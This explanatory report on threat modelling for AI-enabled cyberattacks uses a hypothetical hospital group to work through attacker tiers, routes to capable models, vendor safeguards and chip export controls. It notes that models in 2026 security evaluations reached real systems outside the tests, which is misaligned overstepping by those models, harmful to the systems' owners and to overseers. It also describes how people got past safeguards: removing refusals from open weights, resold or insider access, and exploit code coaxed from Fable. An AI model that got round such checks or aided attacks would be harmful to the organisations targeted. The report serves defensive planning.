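# Threat modelling for AI-enabled cyberattacks when attackers' access to tools is uncertain

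## Threat models, attackers and AI hacking tools

A threat model is a written account of who might attack an organisation, how they would do it, what tools they would use and what harm they could cause. Security teams write one to decide where to put money and staff, since no organisation can guard everything against everyone. Artificial intelligence has made it harder to specify the attackers' tools. Some AI models can now find flaws in software and take over simulated company networks without human help, and the companies that build the strongest models limit who may use them. Anyone estimating the risk of an attack has to judge which models the attackers have, usually with no way to check.

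In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to eleven partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A hospital's security manager could reasonably have concluded from this that criminals did not have such a tool, but that conclusion was good for some months at most. Anthropic also warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was working to release models of this strength generally, once it had good enough safeguards (a vendor's measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans).

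### What a threat model contains

A hypothetical group of six hospitals shares one patient-record system, runs scanners on old software, and exchanges results with an outside laboratory that has a permanent connection to its network. One entry in the group's threat model might describe a criminal gang that enters through the laboratory's connection and locks the record system with ransomware (malicious software that makes data unusable until the victim pays), forcing the hospitals to cancel operations for two weeks. In *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a similar real case, a ransomware attack on the National Health Service supplier Synnovis that significantly affected the public.

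*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest recent guidance on writing such entries. The Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It advises starting from the most severe plausible outcomes and describing each in a scenario that names the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. The next step is to look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers have the most trouble and AI help would matter most. The Forum also recommends writing down the assumptions and revising regularly. The guidance is meant for AI developers deciding when a model needs more safeguards, but a hospital group can use the same parts.

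The hospital group uses the document to decide how many days its staff may take to install a fix on the record system, whether to put the scanners on a separate network, how often to practise restoring data from backups, how many people watch for alarms at night, and what security to demand of the laboratory. A mistake about the attackers affects all of these decisions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, advises clients to revisit supplier assessments and the scope of their test attacks because less capable attackers may now perform better than expected.

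### One attack from start to finish

The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on those stages to analyse over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Five steps are enough to describe the gang's attack on the hospital group.

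A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, such as an error in the program that handles the laboratory's connection. Finding new ones used to take experts weeks or months. Mythos Preview found thousands, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thousand runs that produced this finding and several dozen others cost under $20,000 in total.

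When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it issues a patch, a corrected version of the software that each customer must install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone attacks before the maker has issued a patch. AI companies often use the term more loosely, for any flaw the maker does not yet know about. Many attackers don't need a zero-day. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patch itself shows attackers where the bug is, and everyone who has not installed it stays exposed. A hospital that cannot take its record system offline on a weekday will often be exposed in this way.

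An exploit is a program or procedure that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. AI models were poor at writing exploits until 2026. Carlini and colleagues asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. This ability worried Anthropic more than the model's ability to find flaws, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a primary reason for the restricted release.

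**Getting in.** The gang now runs the exploit against a machine it can reach from the internet, or skips the first two steps and logs in with a stolen password. Agents, meaning AI models set up to use tools and carry out many steps by themselves, use simple methods too. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from four large developers reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

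The gang spreads from the first machine by looking for passwords and connections that lead to others, until it has an administrator's control of the record system. Testers study this step on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to test human or AI attackers. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range in every completed run, according to the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range has stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in.

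The news site Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also gave three reasons to be cautious about the result: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team is less of a reason for caution for a hospital group with no security staff on the night shift than for a bank.

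To cause harm, the gang copies patient files, locks the originals and demands a ransom. In some of the real cases that Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued, attackers asked AI to find sensitive documents in large stores of files and to automate copying from hijacked email accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's director told the US Congress that criminals with little skill now profit from developing and selling ransomware that AI wrote for them (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

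Agents can do technical work at each of these steps, at least in tests. They are weakest at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports average success of 100% on separate exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, the average was 52%, compared with 51% for the previous model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

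### Kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what they can do unaided, how much they can spend and how long they will wait. The table below is a rough sketch, and real groups can fit more than one row.

| Attacker | Skill | Money | Patience | Likely aim at the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | Novice to competent | Little | Days, then moves on | Quick profit, notoriety |
| Criminal group | Mixed, and it buys what it lacks | Past ransoms | Weeks, if the payment looks likely | Ransom, saleable records |
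| State service | High, with its own researchers | A government budget | Months or years | Intelligence, or a foothold for a later crisis |

North Korea's services steal to raise revenue as well as collect intelligence, so they belong partly in the middle row. State attackers are also common. The NCSC's chief executive attributed 75% of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, in a speech covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

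Rodriguez and colleagues argue that only well-resourced attackers could once carry out complex attacks, because some steps, above all finding new flaws and writing exploits, were so demanding. If AI makes those steps much easier, the skill column will no longer be a good guide to who can do what. The effort an attack takes also affects the choice of victim. Meserole points out that thinly defended operators in healthcare, water and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, and expects that to change as more of the work is automated.

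AI developers' danger thresholds are of limited help here. Most concern uplift, the increase in risk from AI tools over the baseline risk from attackers who use little or no AI, and the main worry behind them is that AI will help people with little skill. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of its six members' thresholds, only two name a kind of attacker. Amazon's describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's "high" level concerns people of low to medium skill. The Forum acknowledges that its members' frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, who could do the most damage. It also leaves open whether to worry more about many novices or about one actor able to mount a very large attack. The hospital group can therefore learn little about the bottom row of the table from a vendor's assurance that its model falls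 below a threshold.

### Capability, access, use and intent

Four facts about an AI tool and an attacker are easy to confuse. One is capability, meaning what the model can do when someone directs it and nothing blocks the request. The Zero Energy result measures capability.

Access means whether an attacker can run a model, and which safeguards are working when they do. It depends heavily on how the developer distributes the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and stop it. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, as the AI Security Institute notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

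Use is whether the attacker actually employs the tool. A gang with a profitable method may see no reason to change it. Intent is whether the attacker wants to harm this organisation. A tool does not create that intent, but cheaper attacks can make more victims worth targeting.

Observed attacks can be a poor guide to whether attackers have AI tools, as Britain's experience in autumn 2026 shows. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, a sign of how many flaws AI was uncovering, yet nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Early in November, officials still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. These statements can all be true because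 they concern different counts. But a hospital would have been wrong to treat the lack of an observed rise in September as proof that criminals lacked the tools. It was equally consistent with criminals still learning to use the tools, or using them unnoticed.

The attacks behind that rise did not need the best models either, and relied on capabilities well below the frontier. The NCSC attributed them to freely available hacking frameworks running on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, and found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

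### The unwritten premise

Many risk estimates rate certain attacks, such as those through an unknown flaw, as unlikely because they require the resources of a state. These ratings are based on the assumption that ordinary criminals lack the best tools because a vendor or a government withholds them. If the assumption isn't written down, nobody is responsible for checking it, and the rating stays at "unlikely" even after criminals gain access to those tools.

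The Frontier Model Forum recommends stating the "prerequisites for successful attacks (including necessary tools, skills, and resources)" and the capability levels of different attackers, then revising those assumptions as new intelligence, test results and incident reports come in. If the hospital group had followed this advice in April 2026, its premise might have read, "Until the end of 2026, no criminal group will be able to do us serious harm with AI, because Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview." Written this way, the premise can be split into four claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

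| Claim inside the premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The restriction keeps criminals away from this model | Theft or resale of access to it |
| No other closed model is as good | Rival models' results on comparable tests |
| No open-weight model is as good | The same results for downloadable models |
| Criminals need a model this good to do serious harm | Damaging attacks with weaker tools |

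The trade in illegal access gives reason to doubt the first claim, although the NCSC did not say that resellers had offered Mythos Preview. Evidence against the second appeared within weeks. Meserole cites an AI Security Institute evaluation of 30 April in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range. The third claim lasted longer, until the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three of the Institute's ranges. The fourth was always the weakest, because Synnovis's attackers did their damage two years before Mythos Preview existed.

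When the hospital group cannot tell which tools a gang has, it can list the possible access states, such as only older open-weight models, a current open-weight model, or a current closed model through a reseller. For each access state, the group can ask whether a 30-day deadline for patching the record system would still be good enough. This does not give the group a probability of attack, which also depends on intent, on its defences and on the harm a break-in would cause.

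## Which attackers can get which models

To list an attacker's access states, the hospital group has to ask how that attacker could get a model. Attackers can download open weights, use a vendor's service under a false or stolen identity, train their own model on a stronger model's outputs, steal a vendor's weights, or build a capable model from scratch. Nearly anyone can do the first two, but only states and large companies could realistically do the others.

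### Five routes to a capable model

Open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, under a permissive licence, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The security writer Joshua Saxe estimates in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that eight H200s (Nvidia AI chips) are enough to run it, and that trimmed versions will need less. Such a server sells for several hundred thousand dollars, so few lone operators would buy one, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. Saxe also expects criminals to start selling each other access to privately run models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

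According to Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, attackers need a harness as well as weights and computing power. A harness is the software that gives a model tools it can use. The hacking frameworks that the NCSC found behind Britain's autumn rise in attacks suggest that attackers can get this free as well. The best guide to running costs is the AI Security Institute's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. The model took over a small simulated company in three of ten attempts and refused none of the testers' requests.

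A vendor's service is easier to start with, because the vendor supplies the hardware. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for the general public, costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An attacker's main difficulty is keeping an account, which requires an identity the vendor accepts and a new one after each ban. The illegal resellers that the NCSC describes handle this for attackers.

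*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unskilled attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, often giving the models only vague instructions. The research firm OALABS reconstructed the case from his working files. He was careless enough to edit his own CV on a server he had broken into. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests in total, and none of the flags delayed him for long.

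Accounts that a vendor has vetted are more valuable to an attacker because they come with fewer safeguards. They are harder to get, but an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had been using the model continuously since its release, partly because one member worked for Anthropic as a contractor. The group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. This case counts against the hospital group's premise more directly than the general trade in accounts does, because the premise names this model.

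Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, requires a good starting model, many of the stronger model's answers and the computing power to train on them. AI developers can do this, and so can a state that works with one. A criminal gang has little reason to try when it can download the models those developers release. In the best-known allegation, reported by The Decoder, US government science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its earlier model, Kimi K3, on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The accusation remains unproven.

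Even if Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 does not seem to have gained the hacking skill along with the other abilities. In tests published by the US standards agency NIST, it produced no exploits of the most serious kind, which let an attacker hijack the target, in 41 attempts. The most capable models averaged 20. One explanation The Decoder offers is that Moonshot trained mostly on answers about general knowledge and programming. Anthropic also tries to block distillation directly. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it silently passed suspicious requests to a weaker model and made the switch visible only after researchers complained, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

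An attacker who stole the weights would have the whole model and could use it without the vendor seeing. They would have to break into a company that expects such attempts, copy a very large set of files and then find the hardware to run them. State services are the obvious candidates. There is evidence that vendors take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that a theft has happened. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to tighten security around its weights, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

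Training a model from scratch is the most expensive route. At the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Amodei put the cost at $100 million to $10 billion, and said the industry was now approaching the top of that range. That excludes every criminal group and most governments. Companies outside the United States can do it, as Zhipu and Moonshot have, within whatever limits chip rules set. It is not publicly known whether any intelligence service has secretly trained a strong hacking model, and a hospital has no way to find out.

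### What a vendor can do about misuse

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". This is a fair description of closed models, but it holds for an open-weight model only until someone removes the safeguards.

| Layer | Effect on a closed model | What remains after download |
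|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests it has learned to treat as dangerous | The refusals, until the user trains them away |
| Filters | Separate, smaller AI systems block risky requests and answers | Nothing, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The vendor searches its records for patterns across many sessions | Nothing, since the vendor has no records |
| Account bans | The vendor cuts off a customer it has caught | Nothing, since there is no account |
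| Vetted access | Only customers who pass checks get a model with fewer blocks | Nothing, since nobody checks |

An ordinary hosting company could monitor and ban an attacker who rents an open-weight model from it. The right-hand column covers only attackers who run the model themselves or rent it from a host that doesn't care about misuse.

Anthropic relies mainly on filters to limit what attackers can get from its models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how it sets them. Some requests are plainly harmful, such as one for a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, because a defender looking for flaws in his own software asks for much the same thing as an attacker. Fable's filters block both kinds, along with a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filters will usually land in this band and gain little, but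 the margin also means that the filters block harmless requests from honest users. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the user then got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

No vendor has a filter that always works. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's staff, two governments and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards. None found a technique that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. So it also keeps customers' data for 30 days to find attacks the filters missed and shut down the accounts involved.

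Uren argues that nobody can tell authorised security testing from a crime by looking at the request alone, since the difference is whether the target's owner agreed. Better filters cannot fix this weakness in monitoring. Vendors have responded with vetted access, in which they check the customer instead of guessing the purpose of each request, then loosen the filters for those who pass. Much then depends on every person at every approved organisation and contractor, as the Mythos Preview break-in showed.

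### Restricted release in 2026

In April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to its Project Glasswing partners, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. It announced up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for their work. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Many were software suppliers, and it would be worth asking whether the maker of the hospital group's record system was among them, because the group might then benefit without being a member.

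OpenAI also vets security customers, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber that uses identity checks like those banks make. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, it offered approved defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with a limited group (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). For its next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI again loosened its filters for vetted defenders but kept restrictions on requests that could cause real harm. However, it also released GPT-5.5 to the public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics soon noticed GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

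On 9 June Anthropic changed its approach and released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. An attacker with an ordinary Fable account gets a strong model, but its safeguards block most hacking work. To use the model for the blocked work, the attacker needs a Mythos account or a way around the safeguards.

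Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders.

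Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way to make Fable identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that much weaker ones, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with the report and the models could check it. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

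The order is no longer in force. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the controls were lifted but said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns about foreign users. A defender could easily think the order still applies, because some later news stories, including Martin's December article, mention it without saying that it ended. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request.

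A rule based on nationality does not stop American criminals, and a gang that already uses false identities will not give its real nationality. The order took effect on 12 June, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day. For nearly two weeks, approved defenders could not use Mythos 5, while anyone could download a strong new Chinese model.

Vetting had become routine by autumn. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for a tier based on the work they do. The general models still block most security work. A hospital group with its own security staff could apply for access, but an attacker could also apply using forged documents.

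At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found its misuse filters "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from the six-week delay in training, and Amodei did not say when it would end. It applies to new models, so anyone who already has an account keeps access to Fable 5.2. For the hospital group, the pause postpones one access state, in which a gang uses Anthropic's next model through a false account. It does not affect what the gang can download.

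### Is denying access worth the effort?

Uren thinks governments should largely give up on keeping dangerous models from attackers, which he calls "an unwinnable battle". He bases this on the type of attack most organisations face: "Straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." By June, the man who broke into 14 companies could have done the same with a free model on his own machine, so stronger safeguards on closed models would not have stopped him for long. Uren would rather governments focus on improving security and prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

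Saxe reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Before GLM-5.2, he writes, attackers who wanted a good agent had to use a closed service that logged everything, so getting caught later would expose their methods and targets. He believes this held many of them back. Open weights removed that risk. Meanwhile, the restrictions on Mythos kept the best tool from defenders, who in his view had been fixing flaws faster than attackers exploited them. He favours giving defenders the strongest models quickly, even if some attackers also got access.

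The case for restriction starts with the time it gives defenders to prepare. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and presented Glasswing as a way to prepare for that. Glasswing's partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The AI Security Institute also sees the gap between closed and open models, which it estimated in July at four to seven months, as useful advance notice. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about a lead of around six months, though the threat it discusses is AI systems seizing power. Warning of that length helps a software company more than it helps a hospital that needs a year to replace a scanner.

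Restriction may also leave attackers with worse tools. SecureWorld reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at spotting flaws, but finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. On a wider set of hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which had rarely managed a working Firefox exploit. Kimi K3 failed to produce any top-severity exploit. So in the summer of 2026, an attacker limited to open-weight models was worse off at writing exploits, the step where Mythos had made its largest advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but that is a different test from writing exploits, so some of the disadvantage may remain.

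The claim that restriction makes attackers easier to trace has less evidence behind it. Saxe's account of the logs supports it in principle, though logs help only if somebody reads them in time. In the OALABS case, the closed services had recorded over a thousand sessions, but the researchers learned what the hacker had done from files on a server he had compromised.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different attacks in mind. Uren is right about a gang that uses stolen passwords or flaws with a known patch, and that is the gang most likely to trouble a hospital. Restriction matters more for attacks that need a new exploit against well-kept software. How much it has achieved there is an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence would help to settle it:

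- What attackers do after a ban. If they carry on just as successfully with downloaded models, denial achieves little. Recovered working files can show this, and Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has described one attacker who settled on the Chinese model DeepSeek.
- How many of the flaws found through restricted models had patches in place at ordinary organisations before open-weight models could find them too. The 10,000 discoveries do not answer this, and Anthropic itself says that checking, disclosing and patching are now the bottleneck.
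- How often a vendor's records have stopped an attack or identified the person behind it.
- How many damaging attacks needed an exploit that the open-weight models of the day could not write.

Even when a vendor restricts access to its model, it is sensible for a hospital group to plan as though the restriction will fail. The group has no say in the vendor's policy and would bear the loss if it relied on a restriction that had already failed.

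### The hospital group's table

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls the old assumption that small targets are not worth an expert's time "attacker scarcity". The table does not apply this assumption to anyone who can download a model. It shows a judgement of the situation in December 2026. The bottom row gives the access state that the group should plan for, which is deliberately worse than what the group could prove.

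The state service's entry differs from the others mainly because of closed models. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's two newest models beat. This difference is temporary. Martin cites an NCSC assessment that today's best closed models will probably have open-weight equivalents in 2027, so the group should schedule a review of the first two columns for early that year.

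| Route | Lone operator | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Yes, on rented hardware or through a criminal host | Yes, on rented or its own hardware | Yes, and it can retrain the model for hacking |
| Vendor's service, false or stolen identity | Yes, with safeguards on | Yes, through resellers; a vetted account is possible with an insider's help | Yes, and a vetted account is likely if it wants one |
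| Training on a stronger model's outputs | No | No, but it can download the results of others' work | Possible with the help of an AI company |
| Stealing weights | No | Very unlikely | Possible, but unproven |
| Building its own model | No | No | Only a few states |
| **Plan for** | Kimi K3.1 Pro without safeguards | The same, plus the newest public closed models with safeguards on | The best closed models without safeguards |

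## What export controls on chips limit

The hospital group's plan assumes that even a lone operator can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The United States has been tightening export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022, largely to hold back Chinese companies. Export controls are government rules on who abroad may receive or use a technology. After four years of these controls, a criminal can still run a strong Chinese model, mainly because chip controls restrict making models far more than using them.

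### From a chip to an attack

A developer obtains chips, trains a model on them, and releases or shares the model. An attacker then runs the model to carry out an attack. The developer and the attacker may not know of each other.

Training a frontier model is a single job spread over thousands of chips. The chips continually exchange results, so they need very fast connections. Training can take months, and a developer with too few chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer.

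Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one, and separate copies do not need to communicate. Saxe estimates that one eight-chip server can run GLM-5.2. But a state service that wants agents working on 10,000 organisations at once needs many servers, so a shortage of chips could limit it.

| Link in the chain | Computing it takes | What a chip control can do |
|---|---|---|
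| Obtaining chips | None | Make chips scarcer, later or more expensive |
| Training a strong model | Thousands of connected chips, for weeks or months | Delay the model or make it weaker |
| Releasing or sharing it | Almost none | Nothing |
| Running it | One server for a single attack, many for a large campaign | Limit a large campaign |
| Attacking | Little beyond running the model | Nothing further |

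Once Moonshot releases a model's weights, the gang has a model trained on a cluster it could never have bought. Chip controls can still affect the gang indirectly if they delay or weaken Moonshot's next model.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, US rules controlled where advanced chips went but mostly did not cover who used them remotely. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy these chips, even for a subsidiary abroad. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy chips for its own data centre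 in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips in a Malaysian company's data centre.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before public comment. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, although some news coverage describes the rule as covering data centres inside the embargoed countries.

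Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or 95 servers of the size Saxe describes. A Russian gang that rents one server is far below the threshold, although other sanctions may forbid the sale.

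The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites without triggering the requirement. That arrangement would work well for running thousands of agents, though the sites could not exchange results fast enough to train one large model efficiently. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad.

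BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are.

Each requirement has an exclusion. Data centres may serve embargoed countries' companies without a licence if the work is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers these harmless, but the same chips can train other models, so a data centre would have to know what its customer is running. In the five added countries, companies with a US headquarters or parent do not need the new licence if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia, but it needs a licence if it knows that the site will serve a Chinese customer above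 the threshold.

The rule has hardly begun to affect anyone's computing power. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue, so a Chinese developer could lawfully be training its next model on rented chips in December. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

BIS lists "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among its reasons for the rule, but the rule does nothing about models that already exist. It also removes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and that nobody ever enforced.

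### Smuggling and enforcement

Many restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that they use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, and people in the trade try to hide it, but even a tenth as many chips would be enough for some large clusters.

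The best-known case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. If the suspicion is correct, Megaspeed got around the controls in both ways, by renting out some chips and diverting others.

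Some chips may also go to China legally. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review of licence applications. One condition caps shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity of the same product sold for use in the United States. A threat model that describes China as cut off from American chips is therefore wrong, because chips can reach it through licensed exports as well as smuggling.

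Enforcing the November rule depends on suppliers and data centres identifying their customers, including any indirect owners, which is hard when a customer uses front companies. BIS has some leverage over governments, and threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Businesses seem to be taking the rule seriously, as SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since it appeared. It will take much longer to see whether the rule delays any models.

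### China's draft controls on AI technology

Beijing could restrict the supply of open-weight models more directly than Washington can, because the developers are in China. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The technologies cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring any of these technologies abroad or licensing them for use there.

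China would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could endanger national security and humanity as a whole if non-state groups obtained it.

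The exemptions make that unlikely. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not affect GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ministry promises to license new open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as developers file. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through a website, app or API, because the ministry doesn't count this as exporting the model, though it would count installing one on servers abroad.

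*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

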